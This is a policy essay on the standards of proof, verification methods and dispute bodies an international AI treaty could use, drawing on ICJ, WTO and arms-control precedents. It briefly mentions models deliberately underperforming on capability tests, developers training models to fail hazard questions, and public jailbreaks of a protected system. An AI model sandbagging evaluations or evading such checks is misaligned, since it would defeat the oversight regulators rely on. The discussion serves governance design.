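Access to evidence may be the most serious difference from earlier cases for a state that wants to sue over AI. Australia could measure French fallout in its own food. A government that fears another country's unreleased model has nothing to sample, and the UN panel says that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models even if they had access. The panel estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. These two governments are therefore best placed to obtain the evidence, and neither signed the September Call or the Paris Declaration.

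Whether an AI model can be withdrawn depends on whether its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, which companies decide separately for each model. A company can shut down a model that runs only on its own computers, just as Singapore could have stopped its land reclamation at any point while experts finished their study. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy and strip out the safeguards. A temporary order could prevent publication, but it could not recover copies that people had already made.

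## Standards of proof an AI agreement could adopt

A treaty can separate the question of whether an AI model is dangerous from the question of whether a state has broken a rule. Governments can settle the first question for legal purposes by negotiating a limit, as they did with the "significant quantity" of uranium. An inspector or judge then only has to determine whether someone crossed that limit.

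### Agreeing on the danger in advance

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, who want to halt progress towards superintelligence, use a limit of this kind in their draft treaty. It counts the arithmetic steps used to train a model, known as floating-point operations or FLOP. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they write that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, so they use computation as a proxy.

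They expect fixed numbers to prevent arguments about wording, and cite the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Loose wording caused trouble in SALT II, a 1979 arms agreement that the United States never ratified. It let each side encrypt the radio signals from its missile tests, except where this "impedes verification". By 1984 the United States was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the rule. *Technology and politics*, a chapter in a 1985 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, calls the criterion "poorly defined" and the dispute one of the most serious between the two countries.

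Numerical limits leave some doubt too. In the 1980s the United States also accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton cap, although its seismic estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, so an explosion that measured 250 kilotons might really have been 130. Governments can reduce this kind of doubt by improving their measurements, which could not have settled what "impedes" meant. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site.

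FLOP are easier to bound than explosions because chips have a maximum speed. Under the draft treaty, anyone may keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone who wants to break the ban sooner needs many more hidden chips, which use electricity, require staff and have purchase records.

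The weakness of this approach is that the limit is only a proxy for risk. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even perfect proof that a model stayed under a limit does not establish that the limit reduces risk. Training methods improve, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in three years will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount today. The draft deals with this by letting the head of its technical body change the limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. Like the SPS Agreement's clause on provisional measures, this lets governments act temporarily on incomplete science. They then argue about the science when they revise the limit, and an accused state does not have to argue it.

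A limit on capability would track the danger more closely, but a breach would be harder to prove. "The model scored above 60 per cent" is a provable fact only if the treaty specifies the test, who runs it and how much help the model gets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the science of such evaluations as still in its early stages. A developer may also make a model underperform on the test, so a high score should count as proof that the model crossed the limit, but a low score should not clear it.

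The draft treaty also removes the need to prove intent, which can be difficult. In the Myanmar case, only nine of the fifteen judges were fully convinced that the army's aim was genocide. Under the draft, a tribunal would not have to work out why somebody trained an oversized model, because the text presumes that unauthorised work above the limits aims at superintelligence. That presumption is reasonable for deciding whether to stop a training run, but it would be harsh as a ground for punishment, since it would also cover a university that miscounted its FLOP.

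### What each mistake would cost

Domestic criminal courts apply the same standard of proof to every crime, from petty theft to war crimes (Ross, *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*). Doctors, by contrast, give a cheap, harmless pill on slight evidence of illness but want much stronger evidence before they operate. Louis Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* uses this comparison to argue that the threshold should depend on how much treatment helps the sick and how much it harms the healthy.

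Let p be the probability that a state is in breach. Let A be the cost of acting against a state that has done nothing wrong, and B the cost of failing to act against one that is in breach. As in the calculation about closing Upland's factory, acting has the smaller expected cost when:

p > A ÷ (A + B)

An AI agreement can apply this test separately to each measure it allows. Only the ratio between A and B matters, so the parties have to say how many times worse one mistake is than the other, but they don't have to put a price on a catastrophe.

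Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 data centres and 2 per cent of them are breaking the rules. Inspectors have a remote test that catches 80 per cent of breaches and gives a false alarm at 5 per cent of compliant sites.

| | Sites in breach | Sites obeying the rules | Share in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 20 | 980 | 2 per cent |
| Sites with one alarm | 16 | 49 | about 25 per cent |
| Sites with a second, independent alarm | 12.8 | 2.45 | about 84 per cent |
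| Sites with a third, independent alarm | 10.2 | 0.1 | about 99 per cent |

After one alarm, a site is three times more likely to be innocent than guilty, because innocent sites far outnumber guilty ones and some of them set off false alarms. People who hear "5 per cent false alarms" tend to conclude that a flagged site is 95 per cent likely to be guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* lists this error, the base rate fallacy, among the mistakes people make with evidence at trial.

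If missing a breach is 20 times as bad as inspecting an innocent site, an inspection is justified when the probability of a breach is above 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8 per cent. A single alarm is then enough to justify an immediate inspection. Even if a second remote test finds no sign of a breach, the probability is still about 6 per cent, so the inspectors should go. If punishing an innocent state is nine times as bad as leaving a guilty one unpunished, the threshold for sanctions is 90 per cent, and two alarms are not enough to reach it.

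These figures depend heavily on the 2 per cent starting point. If a state has hidden sites before and 20 per cent of its sites are probably in breach, one alarm raises the probability to 80 per cent and two raise it to 98. The same evidence would then justify sanctions against one state but not another. Kaplow (2013), *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, avoids this problem by restating legal rules in terms of the strength of the evidence. An alarm is 16 times as likely at a guilty site as at an innocent one, whichever state owns the site, and two independent alarms are 256 times as likely. Raising the probability from 2 per cent to 90 would require evidence 441 times as likely at a guilty site.

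A treaty could let inspectors use a state's history when they choose where to look, but require the same strength of evidence against every state before anyone declares a breach. This would discard some real information about which states cheat. It would also keep a tribunal from convicting a government largely on its reputation, which is roughly what happened to Iraq.

### A ladder of standards

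Tribunals and inspectors already use standards of proof that could apply to each step. The cost ratios here are invented, but their order would be hard to dispute.

| Decision | Standard of proof | Who has used it | Illustrative costs | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Plausible indications of a risk | ITLOS, on seabed mining | B = 99A | 1 per cent |
| Inspect a site | Reasonable grounds | Chemical weapons investigators | B = 20A | 4.8 per cent |
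| Halt an activity temporarily | Real and imminent risk | ICJ, for provisional measures | B = 4A | 20 per cent |
| Declare a breach | Clear and convincing evidence | Trail Smelter arbitrators | A = 3B | 75 per cent |
| Impose sanctions or use force | Near-conclusive evidence | ICJ, for genocide | A = 9B or more | 90 per cent or more |

In the example, the 2 per cent starting point is above the threshold for demanding information. An agreement could therefore require routine declarations from every site, even those not under suspicion, and require plausible indications only for further questions. One alarm justifies an inspection, two justify declaring a breach, and three justify sanctions.

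A temporary halt requires evidence about timing as well as the breach. At 25 per cent, a single alarm passes the threshold in the table, but the ICJ's test also depends on whether the harm would come before the next decision. A halt makes sense if a suspect training run will finish next week, or if a company is about to publish a model's weights. If the run has five months left, inspectors can visit while it continues.

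The halt should also expire. Suppose inspectors can finish their work in one month. If the halt lasts six months but prevents no more harm than a one-month halt would, it costs an innocent company six times as much, and the threshold rises from 20 per cent to 60 per cent. An extension should therefore require stronger evidence than the original order. The accused state could obstruct the inspectors until the halt expires, so the month should count only the days on which they have access.

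The balance of probabilities would be too low a standard for declaring a breach, because sanctions and retaliation may follow. The "fully conclusive" standard, which the ICJ kept for genocide in its November 2026 judgment on Myanmar, would be too high for a rule about counting FLOP. Marko Milanovic thinks this standard is in practice the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt (*Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

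He also describes how the Court treated evidence that others had gathered to different standards. The judges thought the methods of one UN fact-finding mission were rigorous, but they used its report with some caution because the mission had needed only reasonable grounds to believe its findings. They gave considerable weight to a second UN body that collected evidence to the criminal standard. Inspectors under an AI agreement should also collect evidence to that standard from their first visit. They may need only reasonable grounds to enter a building, but a tribunal may later need the samples and logs they take there to support sanctions.

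The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses almost the same words for the evidence needed to justify an inspection and an air strike, although a mistaken air strike could start a war. It allows an inspection on "credible information" about dangerous AI activities. It allows other states to sabotage or bomb the hardware on "credible evidence" that somebody is working on superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. Force must be necessary, proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort, and the treaty's council reviews it afterwards.

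Hungary would have done better under a graduated standard of proof, which allows stronger measures as the evidence grows. In 1989 its scientists' doubts about the Danube dams would have entitled it to information and a joint study, and perhaps to a short halt. But a halt could not have produced the data that only the finished project could supply. Similarly, if governments can learn what a model does only by completing its training run, a halt delays the evidence as well as the danger, and they will have to choose between a smaller trial run and a ban.

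### When the results are ambiguous

Much of what inspectors find will be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues list the possible responses from mildest to most severe: asking for clarification, concentrating the investigation on the suspicious site, using more intrusive methods, switching off some or all of the state's computing clusters while the investigation continues, and imposing partial penalties. For the first step, the draft treaty requires an accused state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the chemical weapons treaty allows.

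Inspectors could check a data centre by estimating how many operations its chips could have done and asking the operator to account for all of them, but this could easily make an honest operator look guilty. Training commonly reaches only about half of a chip's theoretical speed. If inspectors assumed full speed, an honest centre with 10,000 H100s would appear to have left about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations unaccounted for every month, 13 times the draft treaty's limit for a banned training run. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors use the best speed achievable in practice and help operators reach it. Otherwise, the gap would be as weak a sign of guilt as Iraq's missing records.

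A state may also refuse to answer. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could presume from a refusal that the state is cheating, or could make the refusal a separate breach. The nuclear system already distinguishes refusal from cheating. Carlson explains in *Defining Noncompliance* that a state that breaks its safeguards agreement violates its duty to accept inspections, but only in some circumstances its duty not to acquire nuclear weapons. Making refusal a separate breach is better because inspectors can prove a refusal conclusively. The treaty would need an exception for a state that cannot give access, as Iran argued was the case at its bombed sites.

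Partial penalties are the least convincing item on the list. They are meant to deter a state from committing a large violation through many small ambiguous ones. But if every site with a single alarm incurred a quarter of the full penalty, 49 of the 65 penalised sites would have broken no rules. It is better to combine the evidence from all of a state's sites. A state with ten compliant sites has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in each round of testing, but only about a 1 per cent chance of three or more. Three alarms in one round would justify a much closer look at the state's whole programme.

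### Making developers prove safety

The ICJ refused to make Uruguay prove that its mill was safe, partly because the river treaty did not require it. An AI treaty could require developers to prove safety before they receive a licence. Under the draft treaty, a developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation before it starts. American and Chinese inspectors must then approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse, and withheld data is sufficient grounds. The run therefore cannot go ahead if the inspectors remain in doubt.

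An agreement could set its standard of proof by comparing the harm from licensing a dangerous model with the harm from refusing a safe one. If the first is 99 times as great, inspectors should refuse a licence whenever the chance of danger is above 1 per cent. Developers would struggle to prove safety even to that level by testing. Showing that a model breaks its restrictions less than once in a million tasks takes about three million realistic trials without a failure.

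The alternative is a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators require them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. An AI developer could argue that its model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would prevent such harm even if the model attempted it, or that the model would not attempt it. The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but it weakens as models become more capable. Developers of very capable models would have to rely on safeguards or on the model's good behaviour, and evidence about behaviour is much harder to trust.

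Scher and Thiergart write that ideal rules might depend on international approval of a safety case, but they settled for limits on computation because AI safety is still too poorly understood. Safety is hardest to assess before training, when there is no model to test. A more realistic agreement would license training based on facts that inspectors can check, such as its size and methods, and require a safety case before the developer releases the model or uses it widely. By then the developer has the model and most of the evidence, and needing a licence gives it a reason to disclose what it knows.

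Inspectors would probably review a safety case as the ICJ reviewed Japan's whaling plan, so a well-written one might pass even if the model is dangerous. The treaty can reduce that risk by setting tests and pass marks for every safety case, and by paying outside experts to look for flaws in each one before anyone approves it. Requirements that nobody can meet amount to a ban, and governments would do better to declare the ban openly, as the draft treaty does above 10²⁴ FLOP.

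### Catastrophe, shared errors and hostile requests

If the possible loss is human extinction, B seems to far outweigh everything else. Scher and colleagues compare the creation of a single superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If B is 1,000 times A, the threshold for acting falls to 0.1 per cent. In the example, 2 per cent of sites are in breach before anyone runs a test, so this reasoning would justify punishing all 1,000 sites without any evidence.

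Part of the error is treating inaction as the only alternative to force. Suppose the loss is 1,000 times the harm of a wrongful air strike, an inspection takes two weeks, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the disaster becomes unstoppable in that time. Striking now instead of inspecting first saves, on average, only a hundredth of the loss, so B is 10 times A and the threshold rises to 9 per cent. Force also carries catastrophic risks. If a strike has a 1 per cent chance of starting a war as bad as the AI disaster, and a breach has a 10 per cent chance of leading to that disaster, the strike reduces the expected harm only when the probability of a breach is above 10 per cent.

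Both calculations come out far below 90 per cent. Anyone who believes the highest estimates of AI risk will still think the strictest standard is too demanding, and on their assumptions they are right. The case for a strict standard rests on how badly governments estimate p. In 2003 the American and British governments were far too sure that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and a low threshold would allow a government to act alone on an estimate like that. A strict standard also can't stop a state that expects to be destroyed, as the draft treaty's drafters admit. In practice it would affect the other members, who would know when they had to support the use of force and when they could object.

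Extreme stakes justify a very low standard of proof for information requests and inspections, where a mistake does little harm. They may also justify a short halt on weak evidence if the threatened harm would be irreversible.

The worked example also assumes that the two alarms are independent. If both tests react to the same unusual but legal kind of computing, a site that sets one off by mistake will often set off the other. If half of the innocent sites with one false alarm also produce a second, the chance of a breach after two alarms falls from 84 per cent to 34 per cent. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features built into chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Whistleblowing and interviews both fail if everyone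 involved is loyal enough to lie, so they should probably count as less than two layers. A treaty could require evidence from both machines and people before anyone declares a breach.

Nobody knows the real error rates either, because many of these tools do not exist yet. A determined state will also study the tests and learn to avoid them. If the test in the example caught only 10 per cent of breaches, one alarm would mean a 4 per cent chance of a breach, too low even to justify an inspection. Governments would need to measure the error rates in trials, with skilled teams trying to cheat, before writing any thresholds into a treaty.

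Rivals could also misuse low thresholds, for instance by demanding inspections to steal trade secrets or slow a competitor down. The draft treaty limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. That would stop harassment, but in a country with many of the 1,000 sites, false alarms alone could use up the quota in a single round of testing. Reducing what an inspection reveals would be better. Baker and colleagues suggest tests that show inspectors only whether a site is complying. Inspecting an innocent site would then do less harm, so the formula would justify inspections on even weaker evidence. The history of the chemical weapons treaty suggests that governments are at least as likely to request too few inspections, since no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. If alarms triggered routine inspections automatically, governments would not have to accuse each other.

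## Who would decide disputes under an AI agreement

Even a carefully chosen standard of proof needs someone to apply it. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, have usually refused to let an international court judge them on security matters.

### Consent

With no AI treaty to rely on, a state that wanted to sue over AI today would mostly have to use the declarations in which governments accept the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance. Iceland filed one in February 2026, and Karsu (2026), in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*, counts 75 states that now have one.

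The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* lists no current declaration from China, France or the United States, and Russia and South Korea do not appear in it. China's pre-revolutionary government filed a declaration in 1946, but the People's Republic said in 1972 that it did not recognize that declaration. France withdrew its declaration in 1974, after the Court's order in the Nuclear Tests cases. The United States withdrew its own in October 1985, less than a year after the Court decided that it could hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for rebels there.

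Some of the states that still accept the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction can keep certain disputes out of court. Britain excludes nearly all disputes about nuclear weapons. Britain and Canada each require six months' written notice of a lawsuit and can add new exceptions with immediate effect, so either could exclude a dispute during the notice period. *Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026) calls Canada's 2023 changes an effective withdrawal.

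An AI treaty could contain its own clause sending disputes to the ICJ, but governments can opt out of such clauses too. The Gambia could sue Myanmar because the Genocide Convention has one. The United States and China both rejected that clause through reservations when they joined the convention. The drafters of an AI treaty could forbid such reservations, as the chemical weapons treaty does, but that treaty sends a dispute to the ICJ only if both sides agree.

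If a state ignores a judgment, its opponent can ask the Security Council to enforce it, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025) explains. Nicaragua did so after winning its case in 1986, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

Trade law looks more promising, because the United States and China both accepted the WTO's jurisdiction when they joined, and AI chips are traded goods. In December 2022, China complained to the WTO about American controls on exports of advanced chips. The United States replied that the WTO could not resolve a question of national security, and it relies on Article XXI of the main trade treaty. That article allows a government to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including an "emergency in international relations".

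A panel rejected that reading in 2019, in a dispute over Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. It held that a panel decides for itself whether an emergency exists, then checks only that the measure is a plausible response to it. In December 2022, panels used similar reasoning to rule against American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which has no members, so the rulings never took effect.

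Governments would almost certainly want a security exception in an AI treaty as well. If each government could decide for itself when the exception applied, the treaty's limits on training would constrain governments very little. A narrower exception could let a state keep certain information secret without letting it exceed those limits.

### Asking for an opinion instead

The General Assembly can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, which doesn't require any state's consent. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Assembly may ask any legal question, whereas the UN's specialised agencies may ask only about matters within their own work. In 1996 the Court refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about the legality of using nuclear weapons, because the question fell outside that agency's work, but it answered a similar question from the Assembly.

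Nobody appears to have asked an international court for an advisory opinion on AI. The most useful question would probably be whether the duty of prevention covers serious cross-border harm from AI models, because judges could answer it as a question of law, without deciding how likely such harm is. An opinion would also help a government that needed a legal reason to regulate its own companies.

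But the opinion would not bind the governments that most need persuading. When the Assembly backed the climate opinion in May 2026, the United States and Russia were among the eight states that voted against (allAfrica, 2026). The judges may also disagree about the most serious cases. In 1996 they split seven to seven on whether a state could ever lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. The president cast the deciding vote, and the Court answered that it could not reach a definite conclusion.

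### Withheld evidence

An AI dispute would involve evidence that a government or company will not hand over, and the ICJ has been lenient towards states that keep secrets. In the Corfu Channel case, Albania claimed that Britain had violated its sovereignty by sending warships through the strait on the day they struck the mines. The Court asked for the ships' orders, and Britain refused, citing naval secrecy. The judges drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events showed, and held by fourteen votes to two that the passage had been lawful.

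The same leniency had higher stakes for Bosnia in its genocide case against Serbia. Bosnia wanted the full minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, which controlled the Yugoslav army, to prove that Belgrade had directed the Bosnian Serb forces. Serbia had given the minutes to the UN's war crimes tribunal on condition that parts stayed secret. The ICJ declined to order Serbia to produce them in full, because Bosnia had plenty of other evidence, and then found that Bosnia had not proved Serbia responsible for committing genocide. Judge Al-Khasawneh, who later dissented in the Pulp Mills case, argued that the Court should have demanded the minutes or made Serbia bear the consequences of withholding them.

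Commercial secrets raise the same difficulty. In a separate arbitration over the MOX plant, Ireland asked for passages that Britain had cut from two reports on the plant's economics. The arbitrators rejected the claim two to one in 2003 because they did not think the passages were environmental information that the treaty required Britain to release.

The WTO has been somewhat tougher. In a 1999 dispute over aircraft subsidies, Canada refused to give a panel details of how it had financed a sale, and the Appellate Body held that a panel may draw an unfavourable conclusion from such a refusal. In later disputes over Airbus and Boeing, panels let the other side's approved advisers read sensitive business documents on offline computers in secure rooms.

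Secure rooms would work for training logs and purchase records, but they would be a poor way to protect a model's weights or secret tests. Anyone who obtained the weights would have the model itself, so a leak would do the damage that the treaty is meant to prevent. If a developer saw the questions that test whether a model can help build a biological weapon, it could train the model to fail them, and publishing the questions might itself be dangerous.

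The better solution is to have experts examine the evidence where it is held. Court-appointed experts could run an agreed test on the owner's computers and take away only the result. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors read training code and data on site but not remove any data or storage devices. Scher and Thiergart add that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet, so a state that refuses access now is withholding much more than it would be once remote methods work. The treaty should therefore state the consequences of a refusal, because the ICJ's record suggests that judges may otherwise do nothing about it.

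An accusing government may also have secrets to protect, since it may know about a hidden data centre only from a spy or an intercepted call. If judges saw that material and the accused state did not, the state could not answer the charge. A tribunal could instead use the intelligence to decide where inspectors should look, and declare a breach based on what they find.

### The pace of cases

ITLOS issued its order on tuna four weeks after the request. The sandeel arbitration took about six months from the EU's request for a tribunal, and the panel on Mexico's corn took sixteen months. The ICJ took 28 months to give its climate opinion, nearly four years each for the whaling and pulp mill judgments, and seven years for the Myanmar case.

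If a state had sued over ChatGPT on the day OpenAI released it, 30 November 2022, and the case had lasted as long as the pulp mill case, the judgment would have come in mid-November 2026. The judges would have been ruling on a model that hardly anyone still used, in the same month that Anthropic published its risk rating for Claude Mythos 5.2.

Cases can go faster if the treaty sets a deadline. The sandeel arbitrators had 160 days from the formation of their tribunal, and they still examined an ecosystem model in detail. A dispute about whether somebody exceeded a computing limit should be simpler, but a deadline does not help if one side can withhold or delay the records the arbitrators need.

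### The draft superintelligence agreement

Scher and colleagues avoid courts almost entirely in their draft treaty of November 2025. An Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, sets policy. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General tracks chips, reviews training runs and receives intelligence from the parties. The Council appoints the Director-General, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions.

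The dispute procedure in one proposed AI agreement is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any party can raise a concern about another, which must reply within days. If the reply does not settle the concern, the party that raised it can ask the agreement's Council to step in. The Council can order closed technical sessions or an inspection, and the inspected country must grant access within 24 hours of the Council's decision. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and air strikes on data centres.

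The chemical weapons treaty requires a three-quarters vote to stop an inspection, but the draft AI agreement requires the Council's consensus to start one. If the United States suspected China of a secret training run, China could block both the inspection and any finding that it broke the rules. The procedure would work well against a small country but hardly at all between the United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

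Scher and colleagues expect Washington and Beijing to rely on their own intelligence, and their proposed agreement would require the technical body to pass everything it learns to both, unfiltered. Either country could also take Protective Actions on its own. The Council could condemn such an action afterwards, but only by consensus, so a country that carried out an air strike could veto the criticism if it sat on the Council. In a serious dispute between the two, each would in practice decide for itself whether the other had broken the agreement and whether its own response was justified.

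The parties would also promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but that promise cannot bind a state that never joined. The UN Charter takes priority over other treaties and forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence, but most governments do not accept that it covers a threat that is still some way off, so a training run that might produce superintelligence in a year would be a hard case.

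Other members would have little say, because the Council could amend the treaty without their agreement. A member that left would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or destroy its large chip clusters. Countries might accept these terms because only members could own such clusters. A country that disagreed with the United States and China would have no neutral body to hear its complaint.

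### Four ways to decide

| Who decides | Consent | Speed | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court | Both states must accept its jurisdiction, which the United States and China seldom do | Weeks for a temporary order, usually years for a judgment | Lawyers who depend on outside scientists |
| A standing expert panel whose findings bind a political council | Governments consent once, when they join | Days or weeks, if the panel already has members and rights of access | High, although many candidates will have worked for AI companies |
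| A non-compliance committee | Governments consent once, but the committee only makes recommendations | Months, because the full membership often meets only once a year | A mixture of lawyers, diplomats and scientists |
| Bilateral verification | Two governments, either of which can stop co-operating | Days to raise a complaint, but nothing forces an end to it | High, but every expert works for one side |

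Non-compliance committees are common in environmental treaties. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, any member or the secretariat can refer a case to the Implementation Committee, which looks for an amicable solution. The members then decide collectively whether to offer money or technical help, impose penalties, or both. *Compliance with Science-Based Treaties* (2024) finds that such committees suit minor breaches, especially by governments willing to comply. Under an AI treaty, a committee of this kind would therefore be better suited to a country that had miscounted its chips than to one that was hiding a data centre.

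Bilateral verification has the strongest record in arms control between great powers, but it can leave accusations unresolved for years because no one has the power to rule on them. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where a 1972 treaty limiting missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet government said the radar tracked spacecraft. The two countries argued about it in their private joint commission until the Soviet foreign minister admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty. Six years would be far too long to resolve a dispute over AI.

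A standing expert panel is the best of the four for findings of fact. It would decide only questions such as how much computation a training run used or whether a state refused entry, and the council would then choose the response. The law of the sea provides a precedent in its commission of geologists and other scientists, which reviews how far a country's continental shelf extends. Limits that a country sets on the basis of the commission's recommendations are final and binding.

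A panel that can only advise is much weaker than one that can make binding decisions. In the whaling case, some judges thought the scientific questions should be left to the whaling commission's own scientific committee. The ICJ noted that the committee had no power to make binding assessments. Leaving the questions to it would probably have let Japan continue whaling.

The council also needs a voting rule that prevents it from easily blocking a panel's finding. At the WTO, members adopt a report unless all of them, including the party that won, agree to reject it. An AI treaty could let the council overturn a finding only by a three-quarters vote, with the accuser and the accused abstaining. The council would need more than two members for this rule to work, because the two parties to the dispute could not vote.

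The main objection to a binding panel is that neither Washington nor Beijing would accept one. They probably would not at first, since it could find against them on evidence they would rather keep secret. A more realistic agreement might start with the two countries verifying each other's compliance, and have the panel decide cases involving everyone else. Smaller countries would resent the difference, but they already live with special treatment for the five nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Courts would keep a limited role, interpreting the treaty when the facts are settled. *Compliance with Science-Based Treaties* recommends a similar sequence, in which a court comes last and can draw on the scientific body's findings.

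### Reopening decisions

A finding that a state used 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model will still be true in ten years, but a finding that models of that size are safe may be false within one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. They propose a review conference every three years, and at that rate a training run at their limit would by then produce a model as capable as one that had previously taken 27 times as much computation. They would also ban research into better algorithms, which should slow the change if the ban works.

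The ICJ's own procedure for revising judgments is a poor fit, because it covers only facts that existed when the judges ruled. A state must also apply within six months of discovering the fact and within ten years of the judgment, and the Court has never granted such a request. An AI treaty needs something looser for findings about danger, and the clause might look like this, with illustrative periods:

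1. Any member, or the expert panel itself, may ask to reopen a finding about danger if new evidence from a qualified and respected source casts doubt on it.
2. The panel decides within 30 days whether the older evidence still supports the finding.
3. If it does not, a stricter limit applies at once and lapses after a further 60 days unless the council confirms it. A looser limit waits for the council's approval.
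4. Every finding about danger expires after one year unless the panel renews it.
5. Findings about past conduct stay final, unless somebody discovers decisive evidence that existed at the time.

The test in the first rule comes from the WTO's second ruling on hormones, and the quick but temporary tightening resembles a power that Scher and colleagues give their Director-General. Loosening should be slower because nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. A rival could misuse these rules by producing a steady supply of alarming studies, but because of the expiry date, the panel would have to review all the evidence every year.

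Evidence of safety can also change quickly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty body that had approved the system after the original test would have needed to reconsider within the week.

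Finke mainly examines how an agreement that limits AI should end. He looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that set specific conditions for declaring its purpose achieved. He proposes a five-year agreement in which a new organisation works out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits, taking account of rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and upheaval in society. Governments would approve those conditions themselves, because they may weigh the risks differently from the experts and would be reluctant to give up the decision. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

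He would let a state leave with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Members would then have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. Scher and colleagues' twelve-month notice period would give the remaining members more warning but leave the departing state exposed for longer.

The two proposals also differ in what happens if governments disagree about the science. Under Finke's, the limits would expire, so a government could end them by refusing every condition for five years. Scher and colleagues' agreement has no end date, so either the United States or China could keep the limits indefinitely by refusing to relax them. If the evidence didn't settle a dispute, the rule for deadlock would decide the outcome, as the burden of proof does in court. A single automatic extension of a year or two, renewable only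 if both governments agree, would at least give each a reason to keep negotiating.
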